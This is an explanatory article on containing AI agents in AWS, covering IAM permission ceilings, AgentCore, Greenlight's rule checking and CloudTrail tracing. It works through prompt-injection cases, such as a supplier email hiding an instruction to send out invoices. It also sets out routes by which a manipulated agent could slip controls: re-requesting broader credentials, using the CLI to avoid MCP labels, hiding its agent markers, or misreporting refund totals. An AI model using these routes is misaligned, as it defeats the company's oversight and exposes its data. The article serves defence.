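| Ceiling | What it limits | Who usually sets it |
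|---|---|---|
| Organisation policy, which AWS calls a service control policy | The users and roles in an account or group of accounts | Central security team |
| Resource control policy | Access to resources in those accounts, including requests from outside the company | Central security team |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Security team |
| Session policy | One set of temporary credentials | The program that requests the credentials |

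The permissions boundary is useful when developers choose which role a coding agent uses, because it works without their cooperation. It also limits an agent that could otherwise grant itself more permissions by editing IAM policies. The boundary must prevent the agent from removing it, or it offers little protection.

Organisation policies and resource control policies don't apply to an organisation's management account, which administers the other accounts. A company should avoid running agents there.

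### An agent that summarises a sales file

Suppose a retailer keeps files in an S3 bucket called `retailer-data`. One agent role can read, delete and change access to files in the `sales` and `stock` folders, because the retailer also uses that role to clean up old files. For a task that only needs a summary of November's sales, the retailer issues temporary credentials with a session policy containing this statement:

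```
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:GetObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::retailer-data/sales/*"
}
```

`GetObject` is the S3 action for reading a file, and the last line limits it to the `sales` folder. The role's permissions boundary allows reading and deleting files but not changing who can access them. The organisation policy allows most actions but explicitly denies making files public. The bucket has no policy of its own, and the resource control policy allows all four requests below.

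| Request | Role's own policy | Permissions boundary | Session policy | Organisation policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read November's sales file | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allowed |
| Read November's stock file | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | Denied |
| Delete the sales file | Allows | Allows | Doesn't allow | Allows | Denied |
| Make the sales file public | Allows | Doesn't allow | Doesn't allow | Explicitly denies | Denied |

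If a developer forgot to set the session policy, the agent could read the stock file and delete the sales file. It still couldn't make anything public, because the boundary and the organisation policy apply whether or not the developer sets a session policy.

Preventing an agent from sharing a file is harder than the last row suggests, because anyone who can read an S3 file can also create a temporary link to it that works for whoever has it until it expires. The retailer can block the link's use outside its private network by accepting requests only from that network. AWS recommends this condition for agents, along with others that limit them to particular regions, hours or labelled resources. But IAM can't stop an agent that has read the sales figures from emailing them through a mail service outside AWS. To prevent that, the retailer has to withhold the email tool.

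### When a resource has its own policy

S3 buckets and some other resources can have policies that specify who may use them. If the bucket and the role belong to the same account, the bucket's policy can grant access even if the role's own policy doesn't. When the bucket's policy names the role, the permissions boundary and session policy still limit that access.

A bucket's policy can also grant permission directly to one session of a role. The session can then take the action even if a boundary or session policy leaves it out. AWS's *Permissions for GetFederationToken* describes a similar arrangement for a federated user session, a set of temporary credentials requested by an IAM user. If the retailer's bucket policy let the summary agent's session delete files, the agent could delete them even though its session policy covers only reading. An explicit denial would still stop it, so denying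 an action that an agent must never take is safer than leaving it out.

When the caller and the resource belong to different AWS accounts, both accounts must grant permission. AWS's *Secure multi-tenant AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore resource-based policies* describes a software company whose customer-service agent serves a retailer and a healthcare company. The retailer must allow its own role to call the agent. The software company must also allow that role in two policies, one for the agent and one for the endpoint that callers use to reach it. The call fails if any of these three permissions is missing.

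The healthcare company needs all its calls to come from its private network. The software company adds a policy that explicitly denies calls from anywhere else, so an employee with valid credentials can't use the agent from a laptop at home. No other policy can override that denial.

### Credentials for a single task

AgentCore Runtime runs each agent with an execution role, whose permissions apply to everything the agent does. Runtime's settings can't narrow these permissions for a single call, but a developer who controls the agent's code can request separate credentials for each tool. A tool that reads sales files then can't use the permissions of one that issues refunds.

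The established way to limit an agent's permissions is AssumeRole, an operation in AWS's Security Token Service (STS). The calling program names a role and can add session policies that narrow the role's permissions for that session. According to AWS's *API Operations*, it can add one policy written for that session and up to ten reusable ones. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes for agents.

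The program that requests the credentials also chooses the session policy. So if an agent runs code that its model has written, that code might call AssumeRole again without a session policy and get all the role's permissions. The retailer can prevent this by having a separate tool server request the credentials and denying the agent's own role the permission to do so.

In late November 2026, AWS added another STS operation, GetScopedCredentials. Steele calls it "extremely relevant to limiting agents' access to stuff in the cloud" but leaves the details for a later post. The name suggests that a program can exchange its credentials for a set with fewer permissions. With AssumeRole, an administrator must first create a suitable role and specify who may assume it. If GetScopedCredentials removes this setup, developers could more easily issue separate credentials for each task or sub-agent.

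An agent that has broader credentials can keep using them even after it receives narrower ones. The retailer therefore has to narrow the credentials before giving them to the agent, whichever operation it chooses.

### Separating sessions that share a role

A retailer's refund agent may talk to thousands of customers in a day, each in a separate session. All the sessions normally share one execution role, so if the agent stores customers' photos of damaged goods in S3, every session may have permission to open every customer's photos.

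Since October 2026, administrators have been able to prevent this with session context keys, which are information about a request that a policy can check. The retailer could name each folder after a session and write one policy that lets a session open only the folder matching its own identifier, without creating a separate role for each session. An attempt to open another customer's folder would fail, even if a hidden instruction had told the agent to try. The feature works only on V2 of the Runtime platform.

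This works well for files that belong to one session, but most company data isn't organised that way. An order database is usually arranged by customer or order number, so a session identifier doesn't show which orders the agent may read. A customer who returns a week later may start a new session, which can't open the old folder unless the retailer has planned for it. If a bug in the retailer's app puts two customers in the same session, the policy won't keep their files separate.

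### Limits on who can call AgentCore

Resource control policies, which AWS extended to AgentCore in November 2026, let a central security team block access that a developer has left open by mistake. Suppose a developer lets a contractor's AWS account call the retailer's refund agent for a test and forgets to remove the permission. The security team can deny calls from outside the company by attaching a resource control policy to the whole organisation, a group of accounts or a single account. The contractor then loses access even if nobody finds the forgotten permission.

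These policies limit who can use the retailer's AgentCore resources, but not what the refund agent does elsewhere once somebody has called it. If the agent's role can delete sales files, a resource control policy for AgentCore won't stop it from deleting them. The retailer also needs to narrow the role or protect the S3 bucket.

Many callers sign in to AgentCore Gateway with a signed token (JWT) instead of AWS credentials. Until November, the policies attached to a gateway could restrict these callers only by network details, such as their IP address. Policies can now also check five claims, the pieces of information inside the token:

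| Claim | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The service that issued the token |
| `sub` | The user or program the token identifies |
| `aud` | The system meant to accept it |
| `scope` | The permissions it carries |
| `client_id` | The application that requested it |

For example, the security team could use a resource control policy to require every gateway to accept only tokens from the company's own identity provider. If a developer connected a gateway to a test sign-in service with weak passwords, the policy would block tokens from that service.

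The new conditions control whether a caller can use the gateway, but they can't check a claim outside the list, such as the user's department. AgentCore Runtime can check a department claim before it starts an agent, according to AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*. A company may therefore need to set rules in both places. Claims also don't show what a caller will ask for, so limits on the size of a refund need a different kind of rule.

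STS can also check claims before it lets an outside program take on an IAM role. In February, AWS (2026) added support for selected claims from Google, GitHub, CircleCI and Oracle's cloud. A company whose coding agent runs on GitHub could use these claims to limit which of its automated jobs may take on a role in AWS. The role's permissions then determine what the agent can do, so a broad role remains dangerous even when only the right job can use it.

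### Different rules for people and their agents

A developer may need to delete files by hand but not want a coding agent to do so with the same credentials. An administrator can write a policy that explicitly denies deletion when the label `aws:ViaAWSMCPService`, which the AWS MCP Server adds to requests, is true. AWS then denies the agent's attempts to delete files through the server. The denial doesn't apply when the developer deletes files from the console, because those requests don't have the label.

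A second label names the server that handled the request. A company could use it to let agents change its container clusters only through the MCP server AWS built for that job, not the general one. AWS adds both labels, so an agent can't fake them. A company that runs its own MCP server has to add similar labels in its own code and protect that code from tampering.

The policy doesn't cover requests that bypass AWS's managed servers. If the agent deletes the file with the AWS CLI, the request has no label and looks as if the developer sent it. Even an agent that isn't malicious may try the CLI because the server returned an error.

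AWS recommends either giving the agent a narrower role, which applies to both routes, or removing its ability to run commands. An agent that only answers questions about an AWS account may work well without commands, but a coding agent needs them to build and test software. For most developers, a separate role for the agent is the better choice. They can then use the labels to add stricter rules for requests through the server.

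Steele's method of adding the agent's name to the sign-in token also works for the CLI. An IAM policy can check the token's contents, so it can let the developer read a file but deny the same request from the developer's agent.

In Steele's demonstration, a small program on the developer's Mac checks whether an agent started it and reports the answer to the identity provider. The demonstration uses App Attest, an Apple feature that arrived on Macs with macOS 27, to stop an agent from sending a false answer. App Attest lets the identity provider verify that the answer came from an unaltered copy of the company's program. The program can still be wrong, because an agent could start it in a way that hides the usual signs. Steele presents the demonstration as a way to improve operations, not to lock down a laptop, and relying on it alone to protect important data would be unwise.

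### The confused-deputy problem

Someone can induce a program to misuse its legitimate access, and so act with authority they may not have themselves. Security specialists call this the confused-deputy problem. An agent is especially vulnerable because it takes instructions in ordinary language, which can come from a user, a web page or an email.

The assistant that could show a sales clerk a colleague's salary has this problem. AWS describes a similar assistant shared by sales staff, who are allowed to see contracts, and finance staff, who are allowed to see invoices.

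AWS's solution is to give the assistant credentials that depend on who is asking:

1. The salesperson signs in and receives a signed token that includes the department.
2. The assistant sends the token to STS and asks for a role that can read customer records.
3. STS verifies the token and issues credentials with the tag "Sales". In AWS's example, they last 15 minutes.
4. The assistant uses them to query a table in DynamoDB, an AWS database, where each record's key identifies its department.
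5. IAM compares the tag with the key and allows the query only if they match.

The assistant can't change the tag, because STS takes it from the signed token. The assistant's own role has no access to the table, so it can't skip the exchange either. If an administrator forgets to let STS attach tags, the policy has no department to compare and AWS denies every query, so the mistake doesn't expose any records.

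The method doesn't work everywhere. Amazon Bedrock Knowledge Bases, which lets agents search documents, can filter results by department, but the assistant's own code has to add the filter. IAM can't check the filter, so a manipulated assistant could leave it out. For stronger separation, AWS suggests giving each department its own knowledge base and controlling access to each with IAM.

The problem can return when one agent passes work to another. If the assistant asks a reporting agent to prepare a chart, and the reporting agent uses its own role to fetch the data, the salesperson's limits no longer apply. AWS warns that delegating tasks in this way can expand agents' authority beyond what the original user authorised. The reporting agent should also use credentials tied to the salesperson.

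Even then, an attacker can misuse access that the user legitimately has. Suppose someone in finance asks the assistant to summarise a supplier's email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send the supplier every invoice. The assistant's credentials have the tag "Finance" and the invoices belong to finance, so IAM allows the assistant to read them. The company can prevent the theft by giving the assistant no way to send data outside the company. If the assistant needs to send email for other tasks, the company can run those in a separate session that can't read the invoices.

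## Greenlight and rules checked outside the model

A retailer's refund agent needs permission to issue refunds, but that permission also lets it issue wrong ones, such as refunding goods the customer never returned or entering $450 instead of $45. IAM would allow both requests. Catching these mistakes requires comparing the contents of each request, such as the amount, with the retailer's own rules, which AgentCore Policy already does. Greenlight, in preview since re:Invent 2026, helps companies write the rules and uses mathematical logic to look for gaps in them.

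### An instruction in a prompt and a check at the gateway

The easiest way to limit an agent's refunds is to write "never refund more than $200" in its prompt. The model usually follows this instruction, but it processes it as text, just like the customer's messages. It may stop applying the limit in a long conversation, or accept an email claiming that a manager has waived it. If a model applies the limit 99.9% of the time and 10,000 customers ask for more than $200, it will overpay about ten of them. Preethi C N, the AWS director of AgentCore, told Millward that Greenlight provides "100 percent enforcement instead of the 99.9 percent enforcement".

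Developers can instead put the limit in the code around the model, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model's memory. But AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* points out that a security team then has to read the application's code to find out which rules exist and whether any are missing.

AWS therefore puts the check in AgentCore Gateway. When the model requests a refund, the gateway checks the request against the rules and forwards it to the refund system only if they allow it. If someone manipulates the model into requesting $5,000, the gateway still applies the same rules. Brooker (2026), an AWS engineer, says most existing authorization systems can't express the limits people want for agents and don't work well across different tools. The gateway is a natural place for such limits because calls to many tools pass through it.

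### A $200 refund limit

AgentCore Policy uses rules written in Cedar, an open-source permissions language that AWS created. As in IAM, it denies requests by default, and a "forbid" rule overrides any "permit" rule.

Suppose the retailer wants the agent to refund up to $200 without asking a manager. As a formula, the rule for a refund request *r* is:

```
allowed(r) → amount(r) ≤ 200
```

The arrow means that a request can be allowed only if its amount is $200 or less. In Cedar, the retailer could write:

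```
permit(
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"arn:aws:..."
) when {
  context.input.amount <= 200
};
```

`principal` is the caller, `action` is the refund tool and `resource` is the gateway. The condition at the end checks the amount. AWS documents a similar example with a $500 limit, where the gateway gives Cedar the user's identity and the tool's name and inputs, including the order number and amount.

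| Request | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One refund of $200 | 200 ≤ 200 is true | Allowed |
| One refund of $201 | 201 ≤ 200 is false | Denied before the refund tool runs |
| Two refunds of $150 for the same order | 150 ≤ 200 is true both times | Both allowed, for a total of $300 |

The gateway applied the rule correctly every time, but the customer received $300. The retailer wanted to limit how much the agent could refund on an order, and instead it limited each payment. A rule closer to that intention would add the amount already refunded on order *o*:

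```
allowed(r) → refunded(o) + amount(r) ≤ 200
```

The first refund brings the total to $150, so the gateway allows it. The second would bring it to $300, so the gateway denies it.

This rule depends on the total of earlier refunds, which the refund request doesn't contain. If the agent supplies that total, a manipulated agent can report zero. In August 2026, AWS added temporal policies, which can set rules for a sequence of actions. Companies write them in Dogwood, a new open-source language, according to AInauten's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action*. A record of one session might still miss a refund from the previous day, and two sessions handling the same order at once might both see a total of zero. The refund system is a safer place for this limit because it records every payment, whichever agent or employee requested it.

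Someone in the retailer's finance team also has to decide whether the limit applies per item, per order or per customer, since each needs a different formula. For example, if a customer orders two $150 lamps and both arrive broken, the right refund is $300.

Mismatched units can cause trouble too. Cedar doesn't support floating-point numbers, the usual way for programs to store fractions, so a company might count refunds in cents and write a $200 limit as 20,000. If the refund tool expects dollars, that rule would let the agent pay out $20,000.

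### What a solver proves

The retailer could have found the problem with the two refunds with automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules and assumptions. One common tool is a solver, a program that searches for values that make several statements true at the same time.

To prove that something can't happen, an engineer asks the solver for an example in which it does. Suppose the engineer asks whether the original rule ever allows a single refund over $200. The solver looks for an amount *a* that satisfies both conditions:

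```
a ≤ 200   and   a > 200
```

No number does, so the solver has proved that the rule never allows such a refund. The engineer then asks whether two allowed refunds can add up to more than $200:

```
a ≤ 200   and   b ≤ 200   and   a + b > 200
```

This time the solver can answer with *a* = 150 and *b* = 150, which shows the engineer exactly how the rule fails.

Testing could also find this example, but only if someone thought to try two refunds. Trying every amount up to $1,000, cent by cent, would take 100,000 tests, and trying every pair would take 10 billion. The solver covers all of them by reasoning about the inequalities.

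The engineer still has to ask the right question. A solver asked only about single refunds would report that the rule works, because the formula leaves out the total, which the retailer also cares about.

A proof also depends on how accurately the engineer described the system. In AIwire's *Amazon Taps Automated Reasoning to Safeguard Critical AI Systems* (2024), Neha Rungta of AWS calls the models behind these proofs "a set of declarative statements about what's true of the system". If a statement is wrong, the proof may not apply to the real system. Suppose the refund tool adds $10 for postage after the gateway has checked the amount. The customer could receive $210, even though the solver correctly proved that the rule allows no more than $200.

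### From a company's documents to a blocked action

Greenlight combines a language model, which drafts rules, with automated reasoning, which checks them. Pogorelec (2026), in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*, describes the main steps. For the refund agent, they might look like this:

1. A developer types `govern my agent` in a coding agent such as Kiro, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex.
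2. Greenlight starts from a baseline that denies access to every tool and network destination. The team allows the few that the agent needs, such as the order database and the refund tool.
3. The team chooses materials for the language model to use. These can include the refund manual, security standards, information from AWS Context and logs of the agent's past tool calls. The team can also write its own rules in plain language.
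4. The language model drafts the rules, and Greenlight turns them into formal logic.
5. Automated reasoning looks for rules that conflict and for ways the agent could reach something the team hasn't approved.
6. The team sees which scenarios and which recorded calls each proposed rule would block. It then decides whether to approve the rule.
7. Greenlight sends approved rules to AgentCore Gateway or to Strands Box, an open-source sandbox that isolates an agent from other systems. From then on, every tool call has to pass the check before it runs.

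After deployment, the team can give records of recent activity to Greenlight, which proposes changes for the team to approve. AWS expects this to reduce how often agents need help from people.

In step 5, a conflict might arise because one document requires a refund for every damaged item and another forbids refunds after 30 days. An item found to be damaged on day 31 falls under both rules, so the team has to decide which one takes priority.

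Risky combinations of permissions are harder for people to spot. Reading customer records and sending email to outside addresses may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the records.

The preview in step 6 is better at finding rules that are too strict than rules that are too loose. If the team sees that the $200 limit would have blocked 40 legitimate refunds last month, it can raise the limit or send those cases to a manager. But the rule allows the two $150 refunds, so they won't appear in a list of blocked calls. The team should also review the calls each rule allows.

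If the agent has been paying $300 refunds by mistake for months, a rule drafted from logs of its past behaviour may treat them as normal. The refund manual is a better guide to what the agent should do, and the logs can show where its behaviour differs from the manual.

### What Greenlight adds to AgentCore Policy

Frank Dickson, chief analyst at Dickson Research, points out in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that AgentCore Policy and an open-source toolkit Microsoft released in April already put rules outside the agent. Dickson thinks the real advance is that Greenlight checks the rules themselves before they reach the agent. Its solver considers every order in which the agent could call its tools and searches for one that breaks a rule. Greenlight's rules can also depend on what has happened earlier in a task, although AgentCore customers got a similar option in August with temporal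 policies.

| | AgentCore Policy with Cedar | AWS Greenlight |
|---|---|---|
| Release stage | Generally available | Preview |
| Main job | Checks tool calls against Cedar rules | Drafts rules, analyses them and deploys them |
| Two $150 refunds | Cedar sees each call separately | A rule can take earlier actions in the task into account |
| Where the check runs | AgentCore Gateway | AgentCore Gateway or Strands Box |

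A company can also weaken AgentCore Policy by writing its permit rules too broadly. In an insurance example, AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* starts with one rule that lets every signed-in user call every tool on the gateway. It then adds a forbid rule to stop policyholders from seeing a summary meant for staff. This is convenient, but it undoes the default of denying calls. If a developer later adds a payment tool, every signed-in user can call it until someone writes another forbid rule.

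Size limits may be a problem for companies with many rules. AWS limits AgentCore Policy to 1,000 policies in each policy engine, the component that stores and applies them, and to 200 KB of policies for each resource, such as a gateway. If the average policy is 1 KB, only about 200 will fit on one gateway. LoanLogics, which sells mortgage auditing technology, told Pogorelec that it wants Greenlight to check its agents against the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. If Greenlight has similar limits, LoanLogics would have to combine many of these policies or divide them among gateways.

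### What the guarantee covers

AWS's case for Greenlight combines three claims: that the gateway enforces each rule every time, that the rule matches what the company meant, and that the facts used to check it are true. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger than for the other two.

The gateway runs an ordinary program that always gives the same answer for the same rule and facts, so clever wording in an email doesn't affect the comparison between 201 and 200. But the gateway can check only the calls that reach it. If the refund agent also has a password for the payment system, it can send a refund there directly. According to CBINEWS, AWS acknowledges in Greenlight's documentation that the analysis of an agent's permissions covers the runtime and gateway the customer names, and doesn't rule out that the agent can reach another gateway. The retailer needs IAM permissions and network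 rules to block those other routes.

No proof can establish that a rule matches what the company meant, because the intention exists only in people's heads and in documents written in ordinary language. Garman told the keynote audience that mathematical logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation", Mzekandaba reports. A written formula such as `amount ≤ 200` does have only one meaning, but a language model or a person can misread the refund manual when turning it into a formula. The retailer's rule about single payments was wrong even though it was clear.

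Dickson notes that Greenlight also relies on tools to report accurately what they did. If an identity check returns "verified" for an impostor, Greenlight will apply the rule for verified customers. It can't identify administrators unless a rule or a tool call includes that information. A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover others, so a limit on refunds in "CA" wouldn't apply to an order from "California".

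A check that blocks actions can't make an agent do something it should. For example, it can stop a refund over $200, but it can't ensure that a customer who is owed $80 gets the money.

This matters in an example that Shawn Bice, a vice president at AWS, gave to theCUBE. *AWS executives* (Faye, 2026) describes an airline that rebooks 100,000 travellers a day, so a 1% error rate could strand 1,000 of them. Greenlight suggested a rule that no passenger should be left stranded, and proved that it holds. A gateway could enforce part of this rule by refusing to cancel a traveller's seat until the agent has confirmed another. But no rule can guarantee a seat if a storm cancels every flight. The airline also has to trust the booking system to report correctly that the new seat is confirmed.

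### AWS's record with automated reasoning

AWS has used automated reasoning in its own systems for more than a decade. IAM Access Analyzer uses it to show customers who can reach their resources. For example, it can find a bucket policy that lets an account outside the company read the bucket's files. S3 Block Public Access uses it to check whether any combination of permissions and network settings exposes a bucket to the internet.

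*AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) says that AWS hadn't offered the technique in a customer service until the day before Greenlight's launch. That understates AWS's experience, because customers were already using Access Analyzer and a related Bedrock feature.

This record is good evidence that AWS can build reliable solvers and run them at a large scale, but weaker evidence for Greenlight as a whole. Access Analyzer starts with IAM policies, which are already written in a formal language with exact rules of interpretation, and AWS built the system that enforces them. Greenlight often has to start with ordinary prose, such as a company's refund manual, and the solver can't check whether the language model interpreted it correctly.

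### How accurately software turns language into logic

AWS has published an accuracy figure for a related product, Automated Reasoning checks, a feature of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails that became generally available in August 2025. The feature checks a model's written answers against a company's policy, whereas Greenlight checks an agent's actions. Both products have to turn ordinary language into logic.

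A company uploads a document, and Bedrock extracts variables and rules from it. For the refund policy, the variables might be the amount and whether a manager has approved the refund. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, software then translates the question and the model's answer into values for the variables, and a logical check compares those values with the rules. There are five possible findings. The examples below assume that refunds over $200 need a manager's approval and smaller ones don't.

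| Finding | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The answer follows from the rules | "A $150 refund doesn't need a manager." |
| Invalid | The answer contradicts the rules | "A $250 refund doesn't need a manager." |
| Satisfiable | The answer is true in some cases but not others | "Your refund doesn't need a manager," with no amount given |
| Impossible | The stated facts or the rules contradict one another | The question describes one refund as both $150 and $250 |
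| Translation ambiguous | The software can't settle on one reading | "Big refunds might need someone senior." |

The last finding is useful because it lets the software flag a sentence it can't interpret instead of guessing. Mistakes can still occur when the software assigns high confidence to the wrong reading. If it interprets "the order was $250 and I want $150 back" as a request for a $250 refund, the logical check will reach the wrong conclusion even though its logic is valid.

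AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the figure. A later notice, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025), describes it more narrowly as up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses". This could mean that the feature recognises 99% of correct answers, or that 99% of the answers it accepts are correct. Suppose a model gives 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. On the first reading, the feature accepts 891 of the correct answers and an unknown number of the wrong ones. On the second, if it accepts 891 correct answers, it accepts only nine wrong ones. "Up to" also means that 99% is the best result, not the average.

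Neither reading measures how often the rules extracted from a document match its meaning. The figure also doesn't cover Greenlight, whose language model drafts rules for actions. Once those rules exist, the gateway's check is simpler than Bedrock's, because a tool call already contains the amount in a named field. The main risk of misunderstanding therefore comes earlier, when the model drafts the rule.

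In a guide for start-ups, AWS calls the descriptions of variables "the single most important factor in accuracy" and warns that the model has to guess what vague ones mean. "Amount" could mean the price of an order, the refund requested or the refund already paid. A better description would be "the refund requested in this call, in US dollars, including tax". AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) also says that results depend on how well a customer defines the policy, and introduces tools to help improve that policy.

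A retailer can run its own test of a drafted rule before relying on it. Employees who know the refund policy could pick 100 past cases, including awkward ones with several payments, and write down the right decision for each. They should do this before seeing the rule, so it doesn't influence them. If the rule gives a different answer in five cases, the retailer can check whether the rule or the employees' decision was wrong in each.

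### Vague rules and unwritten ones

Many company rules are hard to turn into formulas. Shashi Bellamkonda, a research director at Infotech, told CBINEWS that finance can set a refund limit, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with upset customers. Security, legal, communications and finance staff may also disagree about what an agent should do. A language model can't draft a rule without a document to work from, and Dickson adds that many policies are in old folders, in the heads of a few long-serving employees, or in exceptions that nobody recorded.

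The retailer could replace "use good judgement" with a measurable rule, such as a $50 credit for any customer whose delivery is more than a week late. The gateway can enforce that rule, but the rule leaves no room for judgement. A customer who missed a funeral because a suit arrived two days late would get nothing. For cases like this, the retailer could let the agent recommend a payment and have an employee approve it.

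AWS addresses these doubts mostly through the review process. The solver finds contradictions, the preview shows what a rule would block, and a person has to approve the result. Dickson praises the documentation for listing the assumptions behind each type of finding, including how the analysis rounds numbers, and for acknowledging that some checks are inconclusive. But Dickson also points out that a rulebook can be mathematically proven consistent and still be wrong.

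Bellamkonda asks what happens when an agent tries something nobody has written a rule about. Greenlight blocks the action if it involves a tool or network destination the team hasn't approved. It's less clear what happens when the agent uses an approved tool in an unexpected way. The Cedar rule above checks only the amount, so it would allow a $150 refund to a bank account that isn't the customer's. The retailer would need another rule requiring the refund to go to the original payment method.

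Furrier called Greenlight the most important launch of the week because companies could use it to prove that agents won't touch sensitive data. He added "if that turns out to be true", Faye reports. Furrier is an analyst at theCUBE, a paid media partner of re:Invent. Several companies have tried the service or plan to use it, but that doesn't show how well its rules work in daily use. AWS hasn't published terms for exporting rules to another provider, according to CBINEWS, so a company that spends months writing rules may find it harder to leave.

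Dickson recommends running new rules in a mode that only logs what they would have blocked, and giving each rule a named owner. Until the company trusts a rule, people should still approve any action that the agent can't undo. For the retailer, a refund sent to a stranger's bank account would need approval, but store credit that the retailer can cancel probably would not.

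## Tracing actions to an agent and finding unknown agents

Suppose an agent deletes the S3 bucket that holds a retailer's product photos, and the photos disappear from the retailer's website. An investigator needs to know which agent deleted the bucket, in which session and for whom. The investigator can use the session to find the conversation in which the agent decided to delete the bucket.

The investigation would start in AWS CloudTrail, which logs who made each request in an account and when. CloudTrail records the deletion of a bucket by default. But S3 deletes only empty buckets, so something must have removed the photos first. CloudTrail records the deletion of individual files only if the company has turned on more detailed logging. Without it, the investigator can't tell from the log when the photos started being deleted.

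### Why a shared role leaves the question open

A CloudTrail entry might show that the role `web-team` deleted a bucket at 2:14 a.m. If eight engineers and their coding agents all use that role, any of them could have sent the request. AWS gives a similar example, where tracing a request from a role called `BusinessAnalytics` to a user takes extra work. Agents make tracing harder because an engineer would probably remember deleting a bucket by hand, but may never have noticed an agent doing it.

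Agents in AgentCore can have the same problem. In *When AI Agents Call AWS, Who Does AWS Think They Are?*, Ellin (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to list some S3 buckets. CloudTrail then shows a name like `agentcore-bot` instead of the user's. AgentCore Gateway checks the user's token but by default doesn't pass the user's identity to the tool, which then calls AWS under its own role.

Ellin, who works for the access software company Teleport, proposes a small program at the gateway that copies the user's name into the tool's inputs. The tool can then return only that user's orders. Ellin writes that CloudTrail will also record the user, but the code in the post isn't enough for that, because a tool that receives a name as an input still calls AWS under its own role unless it also requests credentials tied to the user.

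### Trusted identity propagation

AWS has spent years trying to connect roles to people. In 2021, it added a "source identity" to role sessions. This value identifies the user or application and stays attached when a program uses one role to take on another. AWS (2021) said this would save investigators from piecing together several log entries. However, a single value has little room to identify a user, an agent and a session.

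Trusted identity propagation goes further by passing information about the user to the AWS service that receives a request. According to AWS's *Trusted identity propagation overview*, the service can use this information to decide what the user may see, and administrators can audit who opened which data. AWS (2024) described an earlier form that relied on IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for employees. That form put the user's ID in the `OnBehalfOf` part of the CloudTrail entry, but the ID didn't show whether the user or the user's agent had acted.

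In November 2026, AWS launched an enhanced version that can also carry facts about the agent. For a coding agent on an engineer's laptop, it could work like this:

1. The agent needs AWS credentials, so a program on the laptop asks the company's identity provider for a token.
2. The identity provider adds the names of the engineer and the agent, along with the agent's session number, and signs the token.
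3. STS verifies the signature and issues temporary credentials for a role, with those facts attached.
4. The agent uses the credentials to request the deletion, and IAM can check the facts before it decides.
5. CloudTrail records the request together with the facts.

AWS checks that a trusted identity provider signed the token, but it doesn't check that everything in the token is true. If the provider wrongly labels an agent as a person, CloudTrail will record the wrong label.

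### Steele's CloudTrail record

In Steele's demonstration of 1 December, a coding agent called Amp used this method to sign in to AWS from a Mac. CloudTrail recorded these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Role | `agent-creds-demo` | The set of permissions behind the request |
| Role session name | `aidan@amp` | A label for this use of the role |
| `onBehalfOf`, `subject` | `aidan` | The person for whom the agent made the call |
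| `agent` | `amp` | The agent's name |
| `agent_session` | A long number starting `T-01a23088` | The conversation in which the agent was working |
| `device_serial` | The Mac's serial number | The computer |
| `agent_evidence` | `env` | How the program recognised the agent |
| `eventName` | `GetCallerIdentity` | The request |

The investigator would learn no more from the role alone than from the `web-team` entry. The role session name is weak evidence because programs usually set their own. The person's name, the agent's name and the session number are stronger evidence because they come from the signed token.

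The session number is the most useful of these for finding out why something happened. Steele gives the example of a missing S3 bucket, which an administrator could trace to an Amp thread. The thread might show that the engineer asked for the deletion, or that the agent misread a request to clean up old test files. If the engineer has deleted the thread, the session number can't help explain what happened, so a company relying on this method should keep agents' conversations for as long as it keeps the logs.

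`GetCallerIdentity` is a harmless request that returns the identity behind a set of credentials. The entry shows that the facts reach CloudTrail through STS, but Steele didn't publish an entry for an S3 deletion. A company should test the services it cares about before relying on them in an investigation. It should also review the demonstration's code before using it, since an AI model wrote all of it and Steele hasn't checked it closely.

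### Why detection on laptops is best-effort

The value `env` means that Steele's program recognised Amp from its environment variables, which are named values that a coding agent passes to the programs it starts. Steele calls the detection "best-effort" because a malicious agent could start the AWS CLI without those variables and detach it from the program that launched it. App Attest can't recover the information missing in that case.

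An agent can also lose its label by accident, for example by running a command in a container that doesn't receive the variables. CloudTrail would then show the engineer's name and no agent. An engineer could also set the variables by hand and blame an agent for the deletion. The label is good enough for sorting out everyday mistakes, but an employer shouldn't discipline anyone based on it alone.

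Steele's program encrypts the credentials it saves on the laptop with a key that other applications can't use. It also ties the encryption to the result of the agent check, so if it detects an agent, it can't unlock credentials it saved for the engineer's own use, which would carry the wrong label.

### Agents that work through a screen

CloudTrail is less helpful when an agent uses an old program through WorkSpaces. If the agent types the wrong amount into an insurance claim, it does so inside the program, without sending AWS a request that names the claim. AWS added two features to address this in November, according to *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입* (최, 2026).

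One feature lets an agent sign in on an employee's behalf, with that employee's permissions. AWS authenticates the employee and the agent separately, through the company's existing identity service, and records both identities. A second feature, session replay, captures the screen just before each action and assembles the images into a video. It also produces a report and an AI-written summary, and stores everything in an S3 bucket the company chooses. If an amount is wrong, the images are better evidence of what happened than the summary, which can contain mistakes. The agent and the employee it works for shouldn't have permission to delete files from that bucket.

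### Finding agents nobody registered

An engineer can start an agent on a company server for a short experiment and forget to turn it off. The agent may keep its permissions for months, even after the engineer leaves, and nobody will investigate it until something goes wrong.

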